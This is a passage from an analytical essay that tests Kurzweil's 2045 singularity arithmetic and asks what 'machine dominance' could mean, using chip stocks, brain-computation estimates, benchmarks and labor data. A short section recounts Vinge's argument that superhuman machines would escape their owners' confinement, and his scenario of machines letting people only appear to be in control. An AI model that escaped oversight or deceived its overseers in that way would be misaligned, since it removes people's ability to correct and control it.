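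A larger problem is that the calculation needs computing to improve faster than Kurzweil's own doubling time allows. Spending stays at $1 trillion a year in both halves of the calculation, so the whole billionfold gain has to come from cheaper computing. That gain is about 30 doublings, and to fit them into the 13 years from 2032 to 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months. Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about a year and says a billionfold gain takes thirty years.

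At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy about 8,000 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2032. The computing capacity produced in 2045 would then be about 8,000 times humanity's, and the billionfold margin would come around 2062. Extra spending couldn't close the gap by 2045, because that would take about a thousand times the output of today's world economy.

Kurzweil's second level of growth, the rise in the growth rate itself, closes part of the gap. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he says a billionfold gain will take 30 years, then corrects this to 25 to account for that rise. He also gives 25 years in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). That is still nearly twice the time available, and 25 years from 2032 is 2057.

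Kurzweil also gives higher figures for the starting point. In the questions and answers, $1,000 buys about a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, or 10^19 cps. The book allows for as much as 10^20 cps in the early 2030s, with specialized chips and spare capacity borrowed over the internet. Reaching 10^26 cps in 2045 from either figure requires doubling about every eight months, which is close to what his fitted formula gives for those years. But at 10^20 cps for $1,000, a year's production in the early 2030s is already a thousand times humanity's capacity, so parity must have come earlier, in the 2020s.

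The fitted formula leads to the same conclusion. It reaches 10^17 cps per $1,000 at the end of 2025 and 10^26 23 years later, in the second half of 2048. The appendix dates the second figure to about 2049, four years later than the chapter that sets the date of the singularity does. For 2045 the formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 cps, which makes a year's output about 24 million times humanity's capacity.

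Kurzweil seems to have combined a cautious figure for the early 2030s with a generous one for the mid-2040s. On his curve, the billionfold margin arrives four years later than he forecast, a small error for a forecast made forty years ahead. But the curve can't support both of his dates, because it puts yearly parity in 2025 or 2026 rather than the early 2030s.

### Why a billion?

Even if the arithmetic were correct, it would date the singularity only for someone who accepted Kurzweil's billionfold margin. AI Impacts finds no explanation of why a profound disruption should occur only when machines are a billion times ahead, rather than at parity. It suggests the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, also notes that Kurzweil never says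 why he chose a billion over a million or a trillion.

The date depends heavily on the multiple of humanity's capacity chosen as the threshold. Under the fitted formula, with spending constant at $1 trillion a year, a year's production reaches a million times humanity's capacity in 2042 and a trillion times in 2055. If computing power per dollar instead doubles once a year, each extra factor of a thousand adds ten years.

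The other advantages Kurzweil attributes to machines make the margin harder to defend. He says they share knowledge almost instantly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity, while people use their brains poorly. AI Impacts answers that machines can have some advantages without having an overall advantage. But if Kurzweil is right, machines with the same raw capacity as humanity would already be well ahead of it in the early 2030s, and he would have to explain why so little changes for another decade.

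### Where the software was to come from

The calculation counts every chip as if it were thinking. In 2001 Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He proposed reverse-engineering the brain to supply what was missing. Researchers would scan it in growing detail, build working models of each region, and use them to learn the methods that make human intelligence possible. Engineers would then add those methods to the ones they already had.

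Kurzweil supported the timetable with the same kind of trend. Brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, and researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He considered it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and computers with human-level intelligence by the end of that decade.

AI Impacts objects that this shows software developing fast in some sense, but doesn't measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware progress. Kurzweil also gave no rate for the growth of understanding, though he must have assumed that it grows much more slowly than scanning data. Going from working models of two dozen brain regions to several hundred takes only about four doublings. If the models had multiplied as quickly as the data, neuroscientists would have finished by about 2010, but Kurzweil allowed them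 about twenty years.

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes how engineers built today's AI in a different way. They start with an artificial neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have random strengths. They feed it examples and adjust the connections each time to bring its answers closer to the right ones. The units resemble neurons only loosely, and training them doesn't require a model of the brain's regions. Kurzweil calls this approach connectionism and says people largely ignored it until the mid-2010s, when computing and training data became cheap enough for networks with many layers. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

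This history supports part of Kurzweil's case. He put hardware first, and falling hardware prices did much to make a decades-old idea work. His 2001 essay also mentions a similar route, in which engineers train large neural networks and have computers read all the world's literature. But he thought reverse-engineering the brain was "the most compelling scenario", and he based his dates for the software on brain research.

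The change of route also weakens the calculation. Kurzweil chose 10^16 cps as the capacity needed to reproduce the functions of the brain's regions. A system that doesn't work by reproducing those functions might need far less computing capacity to match a person, or far more. His figure, though still informative about brains, therefore can't be used to estimate how much hardware such a system needs.

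### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In the sequel, Kurzweil still expects the singularity around 2045 and says that progress is on schedule. He also still expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, one in which judges can't tell its written answers from a person's.

He now defines the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He predicts that in the 2030s, links between the brain and the cloud will make the nonbiological part of a mind thousands of times larger than the biological part, and that by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". The margin has shrunk from a billion to millions, and he now compares the two parts of an individual mind instead of using the world's yearly production of computers.

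His estimate of the brain's computing capacity also seems to have fallen. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the sequel, reports that he now puts it at 10^14 cps, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. He had given a range of 10^14 to 10^16 in the Tom Peters interview, so he would have moved from the top of that range to the bottom. However, *Halfway to the Singularity* describes his estimate as consistently 10^16.

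Computing has grown more slowly than he forecast. The sequel gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The two figures agree, since an 11,200-fold increase takes between 13 and 14 doublings, or about 18 years at sixteen months each. Doubling every year over the same period would have produced an increase of about 260,000-fold.

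On the radio program Science Friday, Kurzweil said the latest point on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar, or about 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. His old formula gives 10^16 for 2023, about eighty times as much. The reviewer notes that the last two points on the chart are for Google chips that customers can only rent, so Kurzweil had to work out an equivalent purchase price.

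The second level of growth is also less apparent in the sequel, which describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart, meaning ordinary exponential growth. The reviewer fitted a line to most of the chart and got a doubling every 18.4 months over eighty years. That is only a little slower than the recent rate, so growth sped up only slightly, if at all. The older chart probably bends partly because it included the slow mechanical calculators of the early twentieth century.

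*Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the sequel avoids quantified predictions about the price of computing. But its figures are enough to redo the 2005 calculation. The table holds spending at $1 trillion a year and gives the year in which the computing capacity produced that year reaches each multiple of humanity's.

| Assumptions | Parity | A thousand times | A million times | A billion times |
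|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 book, as stated | Early 2030s | Not given | Not given | 2045 |
| 10^17 cps per $1,000 in 2032, doubling yearly | 2032 | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Formula in the 2005 appendix | 2026 | 2034 | 2042 | 2049 |
| 2023 prices, doubling every 16 months, brain at 10^16 cps | 2036 | 2049 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 2023 prices, doubling every 16 months, brain at 10^14 cps | 2027 | 2040 | 2053 | 2067 |

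None of the recalculated rows reaches a billion by 2045. With the newer prices and the old brain estimate, even parity is delayed until the mid-2030s. The lower brain estimate brings every date forward by about nine years, which offsets most of the delay from slower growth. The last row also assumes that the sixteen-month doubling continues for another four decades. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives a lower forecast, in which $1,000 buys only 10^15 or 10^16 cps in 2045 and 10^19 is the most that might be possible.

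The new criterion is far easier to meet. If the brain runs at 10^14 cps, extending one mind a millionfold takes 10^20 cps. At the sequel's growth rate, that much computing would cost about $8,000 in 2045, so raw computing would no longer be the main obstacle for anyone who could afford that price.

The difficulty then lies in connecting the brain to the machine. The reviewer, who spent much of his career making software run faster, doubts that an interface could even double a person's capacity, and says that Kurzweil knows no better than he does what it would take. He also asks at what point the human brain in the machine would stop mattering. In a mind extended a millionfold, the brain would supply about a millionth of the computing. The nonbiological part would certainly predominate, but it's less clear whether the result would be an enhanced person or a machine with a brain attached.

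The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the sequel, calls Kurzweil's singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". His two margins can cause confusion because the larger one is still quoted. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. This combines the old number with the new comparison. At a doubling every sixteen months, going from a millionfold to a billionfold takes another 13 years.

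## Choosing what to count as dominance and measuring it

Kurzweil's calculation compares machines with people only by raw computing power. Someone who hears that machines will dominate is more likely to picture machines that do most jobs better than people, or machines that nobody can overrule. These would be three different events, and evidence for one can have little bearing on the others.

### Four meanings that come apart

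"Dominance" has at least four plausible meanings: machines carry out more computation than all human brains combined, they outperform people across a wide range of tasks, they do more of the world's intellectual or economic work than people do, or their choices, rather than people's, determine what happens.

Computing power can pass the human level long before other measures of dominance do. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares the brain with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. That is about 400 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to do what one brain does, but nobody had software that would let Fugaku do a person's job. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a world that stays in this condition. Engineers have very powerful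 hardware but can't automate the design work needed to improve it further, so progress levels off and nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

A machine can also outperform people without doing much of their work. If the law allowed only doctors to diagnose patients, a program that diagnosed better than any doctor would diagnose no one. The reverse happened in translation. Programs were translating far more text than human translators long before they could translate as well as a good human, because a rough translation is often good enough when it's free.

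In 2005 Kurzweil gave an example of machines doing essential work without being in charge. Software already routed e-mails and phone calls, read electrocardiograms, landed aircraft and made investment decisions for more than a trillion dollars. He wrote that modern civilization would come to a halt if all of it stopped, but that the programs weren't intelligent enough to organize such a shutdown.

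Control requires very little intelligence. An automatic missile-launch system with a faulty sensor could determine whether millions of people live or die while performing fewer calculations than a phone.

### Which side an enhanced person is on

To total up biological and nonbiological intelligence, we first have to decide how to count people who use machines to think. Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, a superhumanly intelligent computer, is purely a machine. Two combine computers with their users, and the fourth, improving the natural human intellect, would add to the biological side. If biologists doubled everyone's intelligence, machine intelligence would need one more doubling to reach the same ratio.

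Vinge expected the hybrid routes to be easier than building an AI from scratch, because the human brain already contains evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a singularity. He also expects hybrids to be temporary, because the artificial part of an augmented mind would keep growing until the biological part was unnecessary.

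Kurzweil classifies intelligence by material, so one person's mind can be partly biological and partly not. But if chips in the skull count as nonbiological intelligence, it's hard to see why chips in a distant data center shouldn't. Connection speed doesn't support the argument that an implant's closer connection to the brain makes it part of the mind, while a chatbot is only a tool. Vinge thought a direct link of just 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. A person reading a chatbot's answer at 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, or 200 bits as a computer stores them.

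Classifying intelligence as biological or nonbiological works for counting hardware, but not for dividing up what a person and a machine achieve together. In 1993 Vinge guessed that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence, a score that neither the person nor the workstation would have earned alone.

Suppose a person alone solves 40 of 100 problems, an AI system alone solves 60, and the two together solve 80. Adding the AI to the person gains 40 problems, and adding the person to the AI gains 20. These gains total only 60, which leaves 20 of the solved problems unassigned. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the product of joint work, averages what each partner adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It assigns 30 problems to the person (the average of 40 and 20) and 50 to the AI (the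 average of 60 and 40), which gives the AI credit for 62.5 percent of the 80 solved.

If the AI improves until it solves 95 problems alone and the person can't add any, the Shapley value still credits the person with 20, because the person could have solved 40 alone. Counting only what the pair would lose without the person gives the person zero. Both are reasonable ways to share credit, so a claim about the amount of thinking that machines do for their users needs to include the rule used. It also needs scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, which would be one way to score the pair.

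### Installed computing divided by all human brains

The computation ratio avoids the problem of joint work by counting chips on one side and brains on the other:

ratio = installed AI operations per second ÷ (8.3 billion people × operations per second per brain)

For the numerator, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of March 2026. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* lists the H100 at about 15,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by 8 bits gives about 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, or about 4 × 10^22 for the whole stock.

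The figure for the brain is much less certain. Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the brain's connections perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 times a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each crossing. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

He checked this range with other methods. One scaled up to the whole brain from a part whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the early stages of vision. Another set an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He also warned that the science is "very far from settled".

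Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If that rate continues, the total stock will eventually double every nine months too. Growth was faster before. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and its earlier trend, fitted to sales since 2022, had a doubling time of seven months. The table starts from the stock in March 2026 and uses doubling times of both seven and nine months.

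| Operations per second per brain | Ratio in March 2026 | Doublings to parity | Parity at 9 months per doubling | Parity at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.48 | 1.1 | January 2027 | November 2026 |
| 10^14 | 0.048 | 4.4 | July 2029 | October 2028 |
| 10^15 | 0.0048 | 7.7 | January 2032 | September 2030 |
| 10^16 | 0.00048 | 11.0 | July 2034 | September 2032 |
| 10^17 | 0.000048 | 14.3 | January 2037 | August 2034 |

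The highest brain figure is 10,000 times the lowest, a difference of log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 doublings. At nine months per doubling, using the highest figure instead of the lowest delays parity by ten years. On the lowest figure, AI chips would have reached about nine tenths of humanity's capacity by the start of December 2026. If a brain needed 10^21 operations a second, parity would not come until the end of 2046.

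Requiring more than parity also delays the date, but by a known amount. A thousandfold margin takes ten more doublings, or 7.5 years, and Kurzweil's billionfold margin takes thirty doublings, or 22.5 years. Even careful estimates of chip sales can't make the date precise while estimates of the brain's computing power remain so uncertain.

Another problem is that Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The ratio seems to require an estimate of how much thinking the brain does. If software that works differently from the brain can do a person's work with a hundredth of that computing, machines could have most of the world's useful capacity when the ratio is still 0.01.

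The count also makes the chips look better than they are. Epoch AI includes delivered chips that nobody has switched on yet, and it rates every chip at its peak speed. Counting 16-bit operations instead would roughly halve the figure and delay parity by nine months. Memory can also matter more than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

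Counting operations also misses improvements in how well chips run AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months, while the number of 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity is closer to what people want from the chips, but nobody has rated a human brain on the same scale, so it can't replace operations per second in the ratio.

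### What would test Altman's claim about 2028

Sam Altman made the best-known recent claim of this kind at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Outlook Business, he said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. He acknowledged that such projections could be wrong but said they "bear serious consideration".

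Elon Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, and at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he gave the date as 2030 or 2031. Like Altman, he compared machines with humanity as a whole, but neither named a unit for the comparison.

If the unit is operations per second, whether Altman's claim holds depends on how many a brain is estimated to need. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months, it will grow almost thirteenfold in the 33 months from March 2026 to the end of 2028, to about 5 × 10^23 operations per second. Data centers would then exceed humanity's combined capacity only if a brain needs less than about 6 × 10^13, which is in the lower part of Carlsmith's range. If the stock doubles every seven months, that threshold rises to about 1.3 × 10^14. If a brain needs 10^15, the chips would have about 6 percent of humanity's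 capacity at the slower growth rate and 13 percent at the faster one.

Measured by power use, however, people were still ahead by a factor of about six. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.3 billion brains use about 166 gigawatts. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts each, the AI chips of March 2026 would draw about 14 gigawatts, or perhaps 28 with cooling and other equipment. Few would accept power use as a measure of intellectual capacity, since a less efficient system scores higher, but the comparison shows how easily the choice of unit can decide the result.

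Another possible unit is the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. One advantage is that companies already count and sell tokens. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for them seems to be growing much faster than supply. But a token count gives the same weight to a token in a new proof as to one in an advertisement, and it misses the large share of human thinking that people never write down.

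For a fairer test, researchers could sample the intellectual tasks that people are paid to do and estimate how many such tasks the world's data centers could complete in a week, to a professional standard, if they did nothing else. They could then compare this with the number that people complete. The estimate would account for speed, quality and the number of AI systems that can run at once. It would also depend on whether the researchers counted separate tasks or finished projects. If machines can do nine of the ten steps in an experiment but the tenth is essential, they could complete a huge number of steps without being able to finish an experiment alone.

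Altman's version also differs from Kurzweil's in whose intelligence an AI system's work belongs to. Under Altman's wording, the work a system does for its user counts as the data center's, while Kurzweil would be more inclined to count it as part of "our" intelligence. They could therefore agree on all the facts about computing hardware in 2028 and still disagree about whether machines had overtaken people or people had extended themselves.

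### Whether minds add up

The computation ratio's total for humanity is one brain's operations per second multiplied by 8.3 billion. Operations per second add up this way, but intelligence may not. Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but he thinks it isn't obvious that the effect continues as groups grow without limit. A society with ever more members might undergo an intelligence explosion as a kind of super-organism, even if none of its members became smarter, or it might grow without becoming more intelligent.

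The same objection applies to machines, perhaps more strongly. If each of a thousand copies of an AI system has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes. If they all misunderstand the problem in the same way, a million of them will do no better than one. People differ more in what they know and how they think, so a million people could outperform a million copies of a machine as good as any of them.

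"Smarter than all humans combined" can therefore mean two things. Machines could exceed the sum of what people can do separately, as in the computation ratio, or they could outperform humanity as it is organized, with universities, companies, markets and specialists who correct one another. An AI system could beat every individual on Earth in a contest and still discover less in a year than the world's scientists do together.

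### What observers inside and outside would notice

Hutter asks the more basic question of whether anyone could observe an intelligence explosion at all. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, with ordinary people watching from outside. If extra computing power speeds up the whole simulation equally, the minds think faster, but everything around them also happens faster, so they notice no change within their world. If they can see out, the outside world just seems to slow down.

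People outside the simulation would see events move too fast to follow. For a while they could record events and play them back slowly, but with a growing delay. If the simulation ran at a thousand times normal speed, one year of recording would take a thousand years to watch at normal speed. Later their recording equipment would fail to keep up, leaving only coarse statistics such as heat and energy use. An advanced society would also have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

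Outsiders can still check whether nonbiological intelligence dominates in computation, because they can count chips and read electricity meters. Dominance in performance is harder to judge, because someone has to understand an answer well enough to grade it.

The argument is weaker for minds that depend on the physical world. If AI researchers think faster while their experiments take as long as before, they will notice the wait. Hutter recognizes that a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings gets more time to think about each observation but has fewer observations to think about. He also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. Outsiders would notice an outward explosion because they would be competing with the computers for resources.

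Even in the inward kind, outsiders could judge some results without understanding how the machines reached them. Mathematical proofs are the best example, because a simple program can check every step of a proof that no person could have found.

### Better at which tasks?

*The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes one such proof, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns problems of finding the best of a vast number of possible arrangements. It implies that for many such problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

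Results on ordinary paid work look quite different. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time succeeded on 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

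Within about a month, one AI system proved something that the world's experts had failed to prove, and another, the best on the index, fell short of a professional on nearly three in five freelance projects. The results come from different systems, but they also measure different things. Every failure lowers a system's score on the index, while a famous proof is a success no matter how many other problems the system failed to solve.

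If dominance means beating every person at some important task, one can say that machines have reached it. If it means matching professionals on most projects, machines still fall short on the index, though the remaining gap is much smaller than the one they closed in the past year. If it means doing better than people at virtually everything, no score on the index could establish it, because the index covers only work that freelancers can do remotely.

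The index can't measure a large margin either. A system that matched the professional on every project would score 100 percent, and so would a system ten times as good. Hutter's chess example shows that calling machines "a million times more intelligent" than people means nothing unless the scale is specified. If perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and every real player falls below that, a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.999 gains 11 percent. Measuring intelligence I by 1/(1 − I) is equally possible and keeps all players in the same order. On that scale the program goes from 10 to 1,000, a hundredfold gain, and perfect play is infinite.

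Hutter favors defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version averages an agent's expected performance over every environment, giving simpler ones more weight, and produces a number between zero and one. This gives "better across tasks" an exact meaning, but nobody can calculate the score. The best possible agent on this measure, which Hutter calls AIXI, would need infinite computing power. He doubts that people are close to the top of the scale but says he can't rule it out. If they are, machines could surpass them, but never by much.

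### Counting the share of work

The share of work that machines do depends on their price as well as their skill. In Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, machines take over most jobs once they are cheap enough, and the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before.

The change could be quick. Suppose a person does a job for $50,000 a year, and a machine that does it equally well costs $400,000 a year. If the machine's price halves every two years, the two cost the same after six years. Two years later the machine costs $25,000, and an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. A fixed budget also pays for twice as many machines every two years, so one that covered a million machine workers in year six would cover 32 million in year sixteen. People who owned shares in the machines could still grow rich, and some customers would pay extra for a human, but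 machines would have taken over most of the work within a decade.

The US labor market in late 2026 doesn't look like this. HRD America reported in December that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although payrolls had fallen by 6,000. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a Fortune article from the same month, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so that is about one layoff for every 770 jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

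Job counts can miss much of the work that shifts to AI, however. If an AI system takes over most of an accountant's work but she keeps her job, AI's share of the work rises while employment stays the same. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 16 percent of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their work AI did.

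Measuring by money also distorts the comparison, because it understates cheap work. If people produce 100 reports a week at $10 each and machines produce 900 simpler ones at 10 cents each, machines write 90 percent of the reports but account for only about 8 percent of the money. Investment figures overstate the machines' share, because they count what people spend on machines rather than the work machines do. Sevilla notes that AI investment accounted for almost 40 percent of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, but much of that money paid for chips and buildings.

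The growth of the whole economy may be a better sign. Hutter argues that if computers came to dominate the economy, output would grow at about the pace of computing, which he took to double every 18 months. By Roodman's count, the last doubling of world output took 19 years. Machines could do a large and rising share of the world's thinking without making output grow that fast, if human work or physical goods still limited it. But then they wouldn't dominate the economy in the sense used in Hanson's model.

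### Who prevails when people and machines disagree

People still own the machines, and ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of that computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If control follows ownership, even a very high computation ratio would mean that a few companies and one country had become more powerful, and people would not have lost control to the machines.

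Vinge argued that the owners of superhuman machines wouldn't control them for long. He imagines a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while the captors experienced little more than five minutes. Vinge thought that building rules into a machine's mind wouldn't solve the problem, because rules strict enough to work would also make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose work Vinge discusses, held that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use what they produced. The computation ratio can't settle their disagreement about whether superior performance leads to control.

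A direct test of control would examine cases where the person and the AI system disagree. Suppose a manager follows an AI system's advice 100 times in a row, but would have made the same choice without it in 95 of those cases. Only the other five are evidence of who is deciding. It would also matter whether she could reverse those five decisions, and what she would have to give up to do so. As Kurzweil's point about essential software suggests, people can keep the legal right to switch a system off long after they have lost any practical way of managing without it.

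Even this test might fail if the machine were much more capable than the people it dealt with. In the best future Vinge could imagine for people who declined to enhance themselves, the superhuman minds treat them kindly and perhaps let them appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". An observer would then see people win every argument and could wrongly conclude that they were dominant.

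## Testing whether the claim could turn out false

Critics of the singularity often conflate three complaints that need separate answers: that the threshold is too vague to mean anything, that no observation could count against the claim, and that the claim is false. A vague claim can still be refuted. For example, "Everyone in this room is bald" is vague because nobody can say how many hairs make the difference, but one person with a full head of hair refutes it. And a critic who thinks no observation could count against the claim can't also say that the evidence has shown it to be false.

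### A smooth curve has no special date

Mathematics supports the charge that the claim is vague. Walsh (2016) observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and that a curve such as 2^t has a finite slope at every date. How steep the curve looks also depends on the scale, and on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line.

Walsh's argument implies, though Walsh doesn't say so, that any date on the curve would do as well as any other. Moving ten doublings along an exponential multiplies everything by 1,024 and leaves the shape unchanged. This is hard to see on a chart because the line appears to take off near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. If something doubles every year, the line stays below 1 percent of the chart's height until about six and a half years before that edge, so the takeoff seems to come in 2023 on a chart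 that ends in 2030 and in 2053 on one that ends in 2060.

Walsh doubts that the point where machines reach human intelligence is special, though many accounts single it out. Human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice, and these accounts often leave unclear whether machines must pass the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. Some defenders answer that people are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what it should prove, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start runaway growth in intelligence. He accepts that there may be a tipping point but sees no reason to expect it at the human level.

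A word with a vague boundary can still be useful. "Bald" clearly describes some people and not others, even though it has no exact cutoff. People can also set a cutoff when they need one, as legislators did when they made the voting age 18, although people mature gradually. Similarly, a speaker could stipulate that machines dominate research once they do 90 percent of it.

The dominance claim also avoids part of Walsh's objection because it compares two curves. A single exponential has no special point, but two curves can cross at a parity point. Changing the scale doesn't move that point, so if machines score 200 and people score 100, machines are also ahead on a logarithmic scale. A test that requires a larger lead is less robust because the size of the lead depends on the scale, as in Hutter's chess example.

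Stipulating a number makes a claim testable, but it doesn't make the number important. Some thresholds are important because a process behaves differently on either side of them. An epidemic, for example, grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and dies out if each infects fewer. The intelligence explosion has a threshold of this kind, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction implies, but no mechanism produces a similar change at Kurzweil's billionfold margin.

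Suppose machines do some share of the steps in a research project almost instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed. If the machines' share is 50 percent, the project takes half as long. At 90 percent it takes a tenth as long, and at 99 percent a hundredth. Nothing in particular happens at 50 percent, where most people would say that machines had begun to predominate. The big change comes when machines take over the last steps that were holding up the project.

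### Ways to avoid being wrong

A forecaster can keep the claim from being proved false by moving the date. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000. In 1993 Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, but people can still argue about whether he was right because he predicted only the "means". A claim with no date is even harder to prove false, because it has no deadline to miss.

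Moving the predicted date is reasonable if the forecaster also becomes less confident that the singularity will happen. Suppose someone in 1993 gave the singularity an even chance of never happening, and otherwise thought it equally likely to come in any of the next fifty years. If it had not happened by 2023, their estimate of the chance that it ever would should have fallen from 50 percent to 29 percent. A forecaster who keeps naming new dates with the same confidence is ignoring evidence, but that is the forecaster's fault, and someone else can still make a dated claim without later changing the date.

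Changing the definition is harder to detect. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes how a group of researchers tried to assess the arguments for and against a singularity. By 2009 they had found that they couldn't tell what the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity differed on its causes, its timescale, whether it was an event or a period, and whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people. The group later published a volume of essays, most of them followed by a rebuttal from a known critic.

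Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. That makes the claim easier to refute, because it fails if any of the three is missing. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts the first two but rejects discontinuity. He sees no reason to think the next step is more important, on the scale of cosmic history, than earlier increases in complexity.

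Discontinuity is also the hardest feature to test in Eden's account. He describes it partly as the point where traditional measures of intelligence, such as IQ tests, become meaningless. But a measure can break down simply because it is too easy. If every pupil gets full marks on an arithmetic test, the pupils may be no more than competent. Eden himself leaves open whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent, and he calls for a way to measure it.

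In his paper, Eden mainly defends having the debate at all, against critics who dismiss it as a "rapture of the nerds". His best evidence is that many of these critics attack the plots of films. Most serious writers on the subject reject the idea of machines that come to hate people and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to them, so refuting the plot of *The Terminator* doesn't refute their arguments. This shows that the question deserves an answer, but it doesn't make any particular answer more likely.

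The prediction horizon can be tested, though it seems to be the hardest definition to pin down because, by definition, no one can describe what lies beyond it. Researchers could write a thousand yes-or-no questions about events one, two, five and ten years ahead and ask skilled forecasters for probabilities. Answering "50 percent" every time gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecasters do clearly better than that at five years but no better at ten, the horizon lies somewhere in between, and repeating the exercise would show whether it was getting closer. The comparison over time is essential because, as Sandberg notes, experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

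### Whether belief rests on faith

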